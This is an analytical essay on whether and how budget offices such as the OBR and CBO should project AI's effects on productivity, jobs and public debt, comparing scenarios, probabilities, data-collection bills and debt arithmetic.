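In August 2025, a member of the British Parliament asked what plans the Chancellor had to commission the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to assess AI's fiscal implications. In HM Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Treasury minister Lucy Rigby announced no such plans and answered that the OBR independently decides the content of its yearly sustainability report. She also cited the OBR's view that AI could raise productivity growth by a highly uncertain amount.

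Two months later, the OBR published its own estimate of AI's effect on productivity, and in July 2026 it added the scenario for a falling labor share. It did not need a commission to take up AI, but it is also free to drop the subject. A law requiring an annual AI projection would ensure that the series continues, but it would reduce the OBR's control over what it publishes.

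## The case for scenarios without a central projection

Officials could publish a standing AI series without a central projection by describing several possible AI futures, calculating public finances and employment in each, and not saying which is most likely. Dynan and colleagues took this approach in July 2026 with four scenarios for the US federal budget. They considered it "exceedingly difficult" to assign probabilities to the scenarios, so they did not, and they concluded that policies that hold up across different scenarios would be especially valuable.

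### Preparing without knowing the odds

If Congress waits until AI's effects are clear, it can aim its policies at the problems that actually appear, but it might act too late. Dynan and colleagues note that when a surge of Chinese imports put many American factory workers out of work, much of the policy discussion began only after the damage was entrenched. If most of the income from AI went to wealthy owners of capital, waiting could also give them time to build the political strength to block a response.

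The alternative is to start small programs that would help in several scenarios and expand them if necessary. Dynan and colleagues suggest a limited, modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, or a public fund that buys a modest amount of company shares. Congress could also pass a law that starts aid to displaced workers automatically if unemployment stays above a set level. Dynan and colleagues do not estimate what these policies would cost if the worst scenarios never happened, though they think the cost might be small. Without probabilities for the scenarios, it is hard to tell whether the policies are worth that cost.

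Choosing the scenarios also takes judgment about which futures matter. Dynan and colleagues left out a future in which AI has only small effects, one in which it mainly helps lower earners, and one in which people use their higher pay to work less, because they expected these to create little pressure for new fiscal policy. That is reasonable in a paper about policy responses, but an official set with the same omissions could make AI look more disruptive than officials expect.

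### Fan charts and separate scenarios

Budget offices often show uncertainty with a fan chart, which draws the central projection as a line surrounded by widening bands, each covering a stated share of the possible outcomes. They usually base the width of the bands on their past forecast errors. In a set of scenarios, each path has its own assumptions, and the distance between two paths is unrelated to how likely either one is.

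Suppose an office sees a 70 percent chance that unemployment in 2036 will be close to 4 percent, because displaced workers find new jobs, and a 30 percent chance that it will be close to 12 percent, because they do not. The average is:

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 percent

A typical fan chart has one peak. If the office centered its chart on the average, readers would take 6.4 percent as the likeliest rate, although the office thinks a rate near that is very unlikely. A legislature that planned for it would set aside too much for unemployment benefits in one future and about half of what it needed in the other. Separate scenarios at 4 and 12 percent would avoid this mistake. The office could also draw a chart with two peaks, but only if it was willing to state the 70 and 30 percent probabilities.

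It is uncertain whether AI's possible effects form distinct groups like this, but published growth scenarios do differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares five, ranging from a modest boost to growth of 30 percent or more a year, with another at 18 percent.

Forecasts from surveys overlap much more. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups to predict the US economy under different rates of AI progress. The economists' median forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 were 59.2 percent with slow progress, 57.0 with moderate and 55.0 with rapid, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. But the 10th-to-90th percentile range for rapid progress was 45.5 to 61.0 percent, which includes the medians for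 slow and moderate progress. These forecasts look more like one wide spread than separate clusters, although pooling many people's answers can hide clusters that individual forecasters see clearly.

The survey also helps in choosing what to vary between scenarios. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between the AI progress scenarios account for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will advance. Scenarios that differ only in when AI reaches some level of ability would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

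A workshop at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in December 2025 avoided this problem. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop's two scenarios. Both assume that AI matches human experts within five years, but they differ in how quickly businesses and governments adopt it.

### Whether anyone can assign probabilities

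Karger and colleagues also provide the best evidence that experts can put probabilities on AI scenarios. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* reports that their survey included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. On average, the economists put the probability of moderate AI progress by 2030 at 47 percent and rapid progress at 14 percent, which leaves 39 percent for slow progress. The survey also produced a central growth forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expected 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical medium-run baselines and 1.7 percent in long-run ones. A budget office could run a similar survey every year.

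These probabilities may still be unreliable. Testing forecasters' 14 percent estimates means comparing many of them with what happened, and the economy will go through the arrival of advanced AI only once. The numbers also go out of date. The economists answered before the paper came out in spring 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since, so they might give rapid progress a higher probability today. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* adds the practical argument that a scenario gives people one concrete future to discuss, instead of an abstract debate about probabilities.

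Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, favors scenarios but still gives them rough probabilities. His *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023) describes three scenarios. In one, AI raises productivity much as earlier technologies did. In the others, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, arrives within twenty years or within five. He estimated only that each scenario had a probability above 10 percent. He gave the same minimum in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), where AGI arrives in three to five years in the fastest scenario.

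Korinek wants governments to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against all three futures. Teams of experts would regularly update the probabilities, using evidence on AI's abilities, investment, adoption and employment. In a presentation to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, Korinek (2025) asked officials what they would do now if they knew AGI would arrive within one to five years. They could answer without agreeing on how likely that was.

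In the model behind Korinek's 2023 scenarios, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, then collapse in the two AGI scenarios as machines become able to do all human work. If the model is right, a treasury could not tell from rising wages which scenario it was in, which is a reason to plan early. Korinek's minimum probability of 10 percent for each scenario is a sensible compromise, because it is high enough to justify preparing for that scenario and doesn't require officials to decide between 15 and 40 percent.

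### What earlier scenarios achieved

In July 2020, when nobody knew how long the COVID-19 pandemic would last, the OBR published three scenarios. Output returned to its pre-pandemic peak by early 2021 in the upside scenario, by the end of 2022 in the central one, and in the third quarter of 2024 in the downside one. According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), output followed a path between the central and upside scenarios, as did borrowing in the first two years. The scenarios gave the Treasury a reasonably good early estimate of the size of the shock.

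They were much less accurate over five years, mainly because the OBR had assumed the same low inflation in all three. It did not expect the pandemic to push up prices, and it could not have foreseen the energy price shock after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

| In 2024–25 | Central scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise in consumer prices over the forecast period | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| Bank of England interest rate | 0.2% | 4.9% |
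| Oil price per barrel | $43 | $78 |
| Government borrowing | £116 billion | £152 billion |

Public spending was £216 billion higher than in the central scenario, and receipts were £180 billion higher. These errors mostly canceled out, so borrowing was 5.2 percent of GDP, close to the roughly 5 percent in the scenario. Anyone who checked only borrowing would think the central scenario had been accurate.

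AI scenarios could fail in the same way if they varied productivity and unemployment but used a single path for interest rates. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that if investors expect AI to bring rapid growth, interest rates could rise before the growth arrives. Governments with large debts would then pay more interest before they collected any extra tax.

Bank stress tests show how a scenario can lead to action even if nobody thinks it is the most likely outcome. A regulator describes a severe recession, estimates each bank's losses in it and requires the banks that would run short of capital to raise more. In 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The tests work because a rule turns the estimated losses into a capital requirement. No similar rule applies to fiscal scenarios. The UK Treasury must respond to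 the OBR's long-term report, but it does not have to change any tax or spending plan.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) work on climate change suggests how to divide AI's effects between a baseline and scenarios. Britain has a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, so the OBR includes the loss of fuel duty and other emissions-related revenue in its baseline. Receipts from the affected taxes fall from 1.6 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 0.5 percent in 2075–76. The OBR has used a scenario for the damage from warming. In July 2025, it estimated that warming of just under 3°C would reduce GDP by 8 percent by the early 2070s, as Newswav's *UK finances in vulnerable position after reversed spending cuts, says OBR* reported. Its 2024 estimate was 3 percentage points lower. The scenario spared the OBR from predicting the temperature, but it still had to estimate the damage at a given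 temperature, and that estimate changed a lot in a year. Estimates of what a given level of AI would do to jobs and wages could be just as unstable.

### Scoring bills with several scenarios

Congress could not enforce a budget if every bill had four official scores. A budget office could avoid this by keeping one baseline for scoring and publishing a fixed set of AI scenarios beside it. The baseline would extend past trends, perhaps with a small stated allowance for AI like CBO's current 0.1 percentage points. The office would describe it as a convention for comparing bills, not as its view of AI's most likely effects. The OBR already presents its fifty-year projections in a similar way. Josephs and Miles (2026) introduced the latest set in *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* by starting with a baseline path for debt, adding the alternatives one at a time and labeling them all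 "not forecasts".

A plain baseline would work for most bills, but not for one like Senator Wyden's, which extends benefits only when unemployment is high. Suppose such a bill costs nothing in the baseline and $200 billion in a scenario with heavy job losses. If the office gives that scenario a 10 percent chance, the bill's expected cost is $20 billion. If the office refuses to give a probability and scores the bill on the baseline alone, the official cost is zero, and Congress can promise the benefits without paying for them.

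The triggers that Dynan and colleagues suggest have this problem. The office could print the $200 billion next to the zero as a warning, but only the zero would count under budget rules. To score such bills properly, the office would need at least a rough probability.

### Readers look for a forecast

Readers and experts tend to treat a middle or baseline scenario as the forecast. The OBR acknowledges that its July 2020 central scenario "was not an official forecast", yet it evaluates that scenario as its five-year forecast because its last regular forecast came out before the first lockdown. Barhoumi and colleagues write that policymakers cannot assume any single "baseline" AI future, but one of the workshop's two scenarios was called "baseline diffusion". Korinek also used "baseline" for the future in which AGI takes twenty years.

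An office could publish an even number of scenarios, so that none was in the middle, and name each one after its content, such as "slow adoption" or "large job losses". But if it also published a plain baseline for scoring, many readers would take the baseline as the forecast. Labelling the baseline a convention would help only readers who noticed the label. The office could reach more readers by always printing the baseline and the scenarios in the same table, with equal prominence.

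### Politicians can choose the convenient scenario

A finance minister who wanted to cut taxes could quote the scenario with the fastest growth, and an opponent who wanted larger benefits could quote the one with the most job losses. Both would be using official figures. With a central projection, each would have to explain why they departed from it.

Fixed scenarios would make this kind of selection easier to spot. The office would choose them before it saw any bill, use the same set for every major bill and publish all the results together. Each scenario should also cover growth, employment and wages together, so that if a minister cited one for the revenue from an AI boom, the same scenario would also show the job losses. The OBR's scenarios do not yet combine these effects.

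The office would still have to update its scenarios as AI changed, and Barhoumi and colleagues recommend regular revisions. It could announce the dates in advance and run the old and new scenarios side by side for a year, so that a government could not quietly replace a scenario it disliked. Politicians would still quote selectively, but opponents and reporters could point to the other results in the same table.

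## The case for measuring first and leaving projections to others

A government could also decide to publish, for now, neither a central AI projection nor official scenarios. One reason would be that nobody has a good measure of how AI has already affected output and jobs, so any projection would start from a guess. Another would be that competing outside forecasts might inform legislators better than one official number.

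### A productivity pickup with a disputed cause

Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. If AI caused the faster growth, budget offices could reasonably include a larger boost from AI in their baselines. In a July 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the economist Philip Luck argued that the evidence better fits a temporary adjustment (*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*). In Luck's account, firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and they have since cut the extra hours. That raises output per hour only until the surplus is gone.

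Luck begins with national totals. Annual growth in labor input was about 1.3 percentage points lower through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Capital growth slowed too, which he finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labor-saving technology. The labor slowdown could account for the whole pickup in total factor productivity (TFP), and once he subtracts it, technology's contribution is slightly negative.

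The subtraction is the weak step. TFP growth rises whenever firms produce the same output with fewer hours, whatever the reason. If labor receives 60 percent of income, a slowdown of 1.3 points in labor input adds this much to measured TFP growth:

0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 percentage points

The 0.78 points would appear whether firms had let idle workers go or AI had taken over the work. Luck acknowledges that new technology could produce the same pattern in hours and output, so the national totals alone cannot show which happened.

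The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. The weak TFP growth makes it harder to argue that the data show an AI boom. But part of the gap arises because output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment, a gain that TFP excludes. One year is also a short period for a series that economists have to estimate indirectly.

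Luck also compares recent years with earlier episodes. During the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent. After the 2001 recession and the 2009 financial crisis, productivity rose because firms cut labor faster than output fell, and he thinks today's figures look more like those from 2009. The comparison works best for a technology that expands output, because if AI mainly replaced workers, output growth could stay the same while hours fell.

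### What the industry data can rule out

If AI were behind the national pickup, the industries most exposed to it should show the largest gains. CSIS tested this with six measures of exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labor after 2022, or where productivity accelerated through 2024. An industry's tendency to keep surplus workers through 2021 did predict later cutbacks, and it still did when CSIS included it in the same regression as each AI measure.

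This is better evidence than the national totals because it compares two explanations directly. Even so, measurement error could account for some of the link between surplus workers and later cutbacks. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would appear to have kept too many workers and then shed them. The method also compares industries with one another, so it would miss a gain that AI spread evenly across all of them.

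Luck claims only that the results rule out AI effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, the latest year with detailed productivity data by industry. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. He adds that aggregate forecasts now assume effects this large, but the forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does not. CBO's boost of 0.1 percentage points a year is too small for this kind of study to detect, and most of it lies in the future.

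Luck's estimate of the budget cost has a similar problem. CBO calculates that a lasting change of 0.1 points in productivity growth moves the ten-year deficit by roughly $300 billion. From this, Luck estimates that the government would borrow an extra $1.1 trillion if half of the labor-driven pickup reversed, and $2.2 trillion if all of it did. The larger figure corresponds to:

2.2 ÷ 0.3 × 0.1 = about 0.7 percentage points a year

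CBO would make an error of that size only if its baseline assumed that 0.7 points of the recent pickup would last. It expects the economy to grow by just 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, so it seems to expect much of the pickup to fade. If the AI boost alone failed to appear, the error would be about $300 billion, or a little over 1 percent of the projected ten-year deficit.

No economist appears to have published a direct reply to Luck. Elmendorf, the former CBO director, said in the same month that he would use a larger AI boost than CBO does, but he was not responding to Luck. Both could be right, since AI may have done little by 2024 and may do a lot by 2036. Luck wants policymakers to pay for better statistics and to avoid spending money they expect from an AI boom. He does not oppose official AI projections as such.

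### Bills to collect the data

Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would do this, apart from the PREPARE Act. Luck supports the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, which has one Democratic and two Republican sponsors. It would require a monthly survey of job openings, hiring and departures, broken down by industry, occupation and area. Other surveys would follow the same people for years to see how technology affects their earnings and careers. The Census Bureau would add questions on AI to a business survey and publish the answers every quarter, and the Labor and Commerce Departments would report every year on AI's effects on the workforce. That report would draw on existing employment projections but not have to include new ones.

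The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report, within 30 days after each quarter, how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled (Congress Docket, *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts*). The Labor Department could extend the requirement to private companies.

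The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would instead invite AI providers and their business customers to share data on how people use AI, grouped by type of task, place and age. Participation would be voluntary, and federal agencies could not treat a company worse for declining. A public database would contain the combined figures without naming the companies. It could show, for example, that more people were using AI to write code, but not whether their employers had hired fewer programmers.

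The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act*, or AWARE Act, has advanced furthest. It would direct the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to report on the use of AI at work. According to CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*, the committee vote was largely along party lines, with one Democrat in favor.

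| Bill | Source of the data | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI DATA Act | Federal surveys of households and businesses | Sent to a Senate committee, June 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Compulsory reports from large employers | In a Senate committee since November 2025; House version introduced June 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Voluntary reports from AI providers and their customers | Sent to a Senate committee, April 2026 |
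| AWARE Act | Data collection by BLS | Approved by a House committee 19–14, June 2026 |

None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Some states have moved faster. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that California employers will have to give notice from July 2027 when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, and that the state will publish quarterly totals. A Connecticut law on layoff notices took effect in October 2026. New York's legislature passed a broader bill that would make companies with more than 50 employees report each year the jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI. The governor had not signed it by late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey,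 Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

### Why employers struggle to count jobs lost to AI

Since March 2025, New York's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The National Law Review counted more than 160 companies that filed notices in a little over a year, and none of them cited AI. Meanwhile, Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job cuts nationwide, found 142,393 attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded.

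The two counts cover different places and periods, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a company may have reason to tell investors that AI is replacing staff and little reason to tell a labor regulator. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

An honest employer would also have trouble counting the jobs it cut because of AI. Suppose a call center loses some of its customers, installs an AI system and cuts 20 jobs. If it would have cut 12 of them anyway, AI caused the loss of 8, but the manager who fills in the form can't observe what would have happened without the system. A competitor that doesn't use AI might lay off staff because it lost business to this call center, and it would report no AI layoffs. A third company might stop replacing people who leave. The Clarity Act would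 cover this case by asking about unfilled positions, but managers would still have to guess why they had not filled them.

Elmendorf told The Center Square that attempts to determine why people lost their jobs "are generally not very successful, and also not very relevant", because the government should help them whatever the cause. He still favors collecting more data in general. His doubts therefore apply much more to the Clarity Act than to the AI DATA Act, which relies mostly on surveys that measure jobs, hours and earnings without asking why jobs were lost.

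Researchers could then estimate the cause themselves. At a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested two ways to help them. The government could link firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, and add occupations to the wage records employers already file. Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that do not would be more reliable than a checkbox, though firms that adopt AI early may already have been growing faster.

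A budget office can project revenue without separating AI's effects from other causes, because tax receipts depend on total wages and not on why they changed. It would need to separate them to check a projection of AI's effects alone. If employment in 2035 turned out three million below the projection, nobody could be sure how much of the shortfall was due to AI.

Waiting for better data could also go on indefinitely. BLS would have up to 18 months after the AWARE Act became law to start collecting data, and it would need several more years to establish a trend. Even with excellent data on the AI systems of 2026, forecasters would not know what those of 2036 will do. In the meantime, CBO's yearly baseline will still contain an assumption about AI, and poor data are a good reason to keep that assumption modest.

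### Leaving the projections to outside forecasters

Think tanks outside government already study AI's effects on the federal budget, with recent examples including Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) and Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. If several groups published competing projections, legislators could see how much the projections differed. When a single office supplies the estimate, any mistake in it carries over to the analysis of every bill that depends on assumptions about AI.

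The concern is greater because official scores are so influential. Sarin (2026) notes in *Broken Budgeting* that members of Congress called CBO's scores the "biggest challenge" facing the 2023 farm bill, and that lawmakers in both chambers blamed slow scores for delaying it. An official projection of AI's effects could become as influential before anyone knew whether it was accurate. In *Scoring the Score Keepers*, the advocacy group OpenTheBooks considers CBO's routine forecasts generally reliable but its scores of some major laws far off. If CBO does worse when it has few precedents, AI's effects would be hard for it to project.

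As with scenarios, Congress would still need one number to enforce a budget. Suppose three outside models estimate that a tax on AI companies would raise $50 billion, $120 billion and $300 billion. The tax's sponsor would cite $300 billion. Congress could require the average, about $157 billion, but then a group that wanted the tax to look lucrative could publish a fourth estimate of $900 billion and raise the average to about $343 billion. The median would be harder to manipulate, but here it would still rise from $120 billion to $210 billion. To prevent this, someone would have to decide which models to include, and that person would in effect become the official scorekeeper.

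A detailed budget model needs permanent staff, and the likely sponsors include investment firms and AI companies that could profit from a particular answer. Competing projections would expose some of the bias, but only if groups with opposing interests could all afford good models. Universities and foundations could pay for some models, but an annual series needs money every year, and they might stop funding it when their priorities changed.

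Outside forecasters are also less independent of CBO than they look. Luck took his estimate of the budget cost from CBO's own sensitivity analysis, and Dynan and colleagues measured their AI scenarios against CBO's baseline. If that baseline is wrong, many competing estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

An opinion article in The Washington Post recalls that Congress created CBO in 1974 as a counterweight to the White House budget office, so that lawmakers would no longer have to depend on estimates from an often adversarial administration. If CBO stopped making assumptions about AI, the White House would still publish its own growth forecast. An outside group could challenge that forecast, but it would have less standing, and politicians can ignore an unfamiliar model without explaining why. Philip Joyce of the University of Maryland, whose article Econbrowser (2025) reproduces,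 argues that CBO's credibility, built over half a century, makes politicians feel they must explain why its numbers are wrong.

CBO could get much of the benefit of competition by printing outside estimates next to its own and explaining which assumptions account for the differences. Congress would still score bills against one baseline, and readers could see whether CBO's AI assumption was unusually high or low.

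## How AI would enter a budget projection

Once a budget office has chosen an assumption about AI and productivity, it can use its existing models to project debt. The calculation goes from productivity to GDP, then to tax revenue and spending, and finally to interest payments and debt. Dynan and colleagues worked through these steps using CBO's projections, and the simplest of their four scenarios shows how each step works.

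### From productivity to GDP

In that scenario, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP) for thirty years, on top of the 0.1 points CBO already assumes for the first ten. TFP growth averages 1.6 percent a year instead of 1.1. The increase applies only to the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government and makes up about 75 percent of the economy. The direct effect on GDP growth is therefore:

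0.75 × 0.5 = 0.38 percentage points a year

Over thirty years, that alone would make GDP about 12 percent larger. Dynan and colleagues arrive at 16 percent because higher productivity also leads businesses to invest more. That is about 0.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The growth-accounting equation shows how much investment that takes. If capital receives 40 percent of income and people work the same hours as before, capital has to grow about 0.3 points a year faster. The contributions of TFP, capital and labor then add up to:

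0.38 + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.5

The last term is zero because this scenario has no job losses. If AI also slowed the growth of hours worked by 0.2 points a year, the term would be −0.12, which would cancel the whole effect of the extra investment.

### From GDP to revenue and spending

A larger economy brings in more tax because there are more wages, profits and other income to tax (CBO 2024). Revenue hardly changes as a share of GDP, though. In CBO's analysis, 0.5 percentage points of extra TFP growth raises that share by only 0.14 percentage points after thirty years. The share rises because tax thresholds increase with prices or not at all, so people whose real incomes grow pay a larger share of their income in tax.

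Reason magazine (2026) estimates that an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would increase revenue by $834 billion in 2036, or 1.8 percent of GDP. That is roughly what the government would collect from a larger economy at unchanged average tax rates. After ten years of such growth, the economy would be about 10 percent larger, and 10 percent of CBO's projected revenue of 17.8 percent of GDP is about 1.8 percent of GDP. How much this extra revenue reduces the deficit depends on what happens to spending.

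For 2026, CBO's director, Swagel (2026), gave revenue as 17.5 percent of GDP and spending as 23.3 percent, a gap of 5.8 percent. Suppose GDP were 16 percent larger. If revenue and spending were both 16 percent larger too, the gap would still be 5.8 percent of GDP. If spending stayed the same in dollars, it would fall to 20.1 percent of GDP, and the gap would shrink to 2.6 percent. The rules that Dynan and colleagues use put spending somewhere between these two cases:

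| Program | How spending responds to faster growth |
|---|---|
| Social Security | New retirees' benefits rise with wages; existing retirees' benefits rise only with prices |
| Medicare | No change for ten years, then rises with GDP per person |
| Medicaid and children's health insurance | Similar to Medicare, but fewer people are poor enough to qualify |
| Health insurance subsidies, food aid, veterans' benefits | No change |
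| Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year | Rises with inflation for ten years, then gradually returns to growing with GDP |

Dynan and colleagues took most of these rules from CBO but changed the last one. In its own scenarios, CBO assumes that faster growth has no effect on discretionary spending, which would then fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.0 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues did not find this a convincing picture of current policy. Under their rule, discretionary spending falls to 4.5 percent.

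### From deficits to debt

Debt as a share of GDP then follows from a short equation. The primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP, and the growth rate includes inflation:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

With debt at 100 percent of GDP, an interest rate of 3.5 percent, growth of 4 percent and a primary deficit of 2 percent, next year's debt is:

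100 × 1.035 ÷ 1.04 + 2 = 101.5 percent of GDP

If AI raised growth to 4.5 percent, debt would be 101.0 percent of GDP. But if the interest rate also rose by half a point, to 4 percent, debt would be back at 101.5 percent, and the faster growth would not have reduced the burden of existing debt.

CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. The government still gains for a while, because it pays the higher rate only on new borrowing and refinanced debt. Over thirty years, higher GDP and higher interest rates together reduce existing debt by 7 percent of GDP.

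In the first scenario, debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 136 percent, about half the increase in CBO's baseline, where it reaches 175 percent. Of the 39-point difference, 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, 7 from the effect on existing debt and 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP.

### Why the gain is partly illusory

Dynan and colleagues call the improvement at least partly illusory because most of it depends on Congress letting spending grow more slowly than the economy. Retirees' incomes would fall relative to workers', and the country would spend a shrinking share of its income on defense, roads and research. Congress has not usually allowed this. Revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and benefits other than Social Security and the main health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades, and defense spending has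 shown none over the past three. Faster growth would also raise the government's costs because it competes with private employers for staff.

The Social Security saving is the most secure part because it follows from a benefit formula in law. The assumption that defense spending will rise only with inflation for ten years is a projection rule, not a legal requirement. An office that published only the 39-point figure would present the result of this rule as an effect of AI. It could avoid this by also publishing a figure with discretionary spending held at a constant share of GDP.

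Health spending could matter even more. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner assumes that AI raises productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.8 to 2.7 percent a year, and concludes that the deficit would still grow from around 6 percent of GDP today. One reason is higher interest rates. The other is that people would demand more health care as they got richer, and its price would rise because productivity in that sector improves slowly. CBO's rule excludes this effect for Medicare by holding the program's spending fixed for the first ten years, which could explain much of the disagreement. This keeps the calculation simple, but it probably makes faster growth look better for the budget than it would be.

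### How much productivity and interest rates matter

CBO has tested its long-term projections against both variables. The 2023 edition of CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy* started from a baseline in which debt reached 181 percent of GDP in 2053:

| Assumption changed | Debt in 2053, favorable case | Debt in 2053, unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth 0.5 points a year faster or slower | 137% | 228% |
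| Interest rates lower or higher by a gap that widens to about 1.5 points | 143% | 231% |
| Government borrowing has no effect on private investment, or twice the usual effect | 145% | Over 250% |

Half a point of productivity growth therefore matters about as much as a gradual change of 1.5 points in interest rates. The two would probably move together, so AI's net effect would be smaller than a reader might infer from the productivity row by holding interest rates fixed. According to the American Action Forum's summary of the 2024 edition, TFP growth that was half a point slower left output 14 percent lower in 2054. Interest rates were also half a point lower, but debt still reached 211 percent of GDP.

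How far AI would raise interest rates is uncertain. CBO (2026) already expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because of faster productivity growth. Dynan and colleagues point out that an AI boom might attract foreign savings, which would hold rates down, or require so much investment in computing and energy that rates rose further. If rates did not rise in their first scenario, debt would end up lower by another 12 percent of GDP.

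Lower debt would itself reduce interest rates. In a 2019 working paper, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises rates by 0.02 to 0.03 points. By that estimate, cutting debt by 39 points would lower rates by 0.8 to 1.2 points, more than the half point that faster growth adds. An official AI projection should report these two effects separately, because they work in opposite directions and a small change in either could alter the result.

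AI could also change several inputs at once. *Subject to Change*, an older paper from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, combined favorable values for productivity, labor force participation, interest rates and health costs, and then combined unfavorable ones. Productivity growth varied by only 0.3 percentage points in either direction and participation by 2 points, but projected debt after thirty years ranged from 93 to 196 percent of GDP.

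### Inequality, job losses and capital income

The other three scenarios keep the same method and change who receives the extra income and how many people work.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth | Change in jobs | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gains for everyone | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 points |
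| 2. Higher inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | +16% | −49 points |
| 3. Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | Unemployment +1 point, participation −1 point | The richest fifth | +16% | −49 points |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment +2 points, participation −4 points | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 points |

Higher inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. More people remain eligible for Medicaid, but the extra tax revenue more than covers that cost.

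In the third scenario, about 3 million people at any given time are out of work or have left the labor force because of AI, yet debt is the same as in the second. This is because Dynan and colleagues assume that the people who keep their jobs make up for all the lost labor by working more hours or becoming more skilled. They also leave out the extra benefits that people without work would claim. If the lost labor reduced GDP instead, debt would fall by less.

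The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but the same reduction in debt, because the government taxes capital more lightly than labor. Debt ends up at about 126 percent of GDP. If the extra income had gone to both workers and capital owners in the richest fifth, debt would have been 94 points below the baseline, at about 81 percent, which is lower than today. Who receives the income therefore changes debt by 45 points of GDP, more than the gain in the first scenario.

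All of these figures assume that Congress does not respond, which is hard to believe if millions of people permanently lose their jobs and all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually. That is about 16 percent of current GDP, so without new taxes, a few years of payments could use up the whole 49-point improvement. A budget office would be right to leave out such a response from a current-law projection, but the 49 points do not show that mass displacement would be good for the public finances.

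### The labor share as a formula

The calculation behind the OBR's scenario of a falling labor share works for any country:

change in revenue = income shifted from labor to capital × (tax rate on capital − tax rate on labor)

Revenue and shifted income are both shares of GDP. For the United States, the difficult part is choosing the tax rate on capital.

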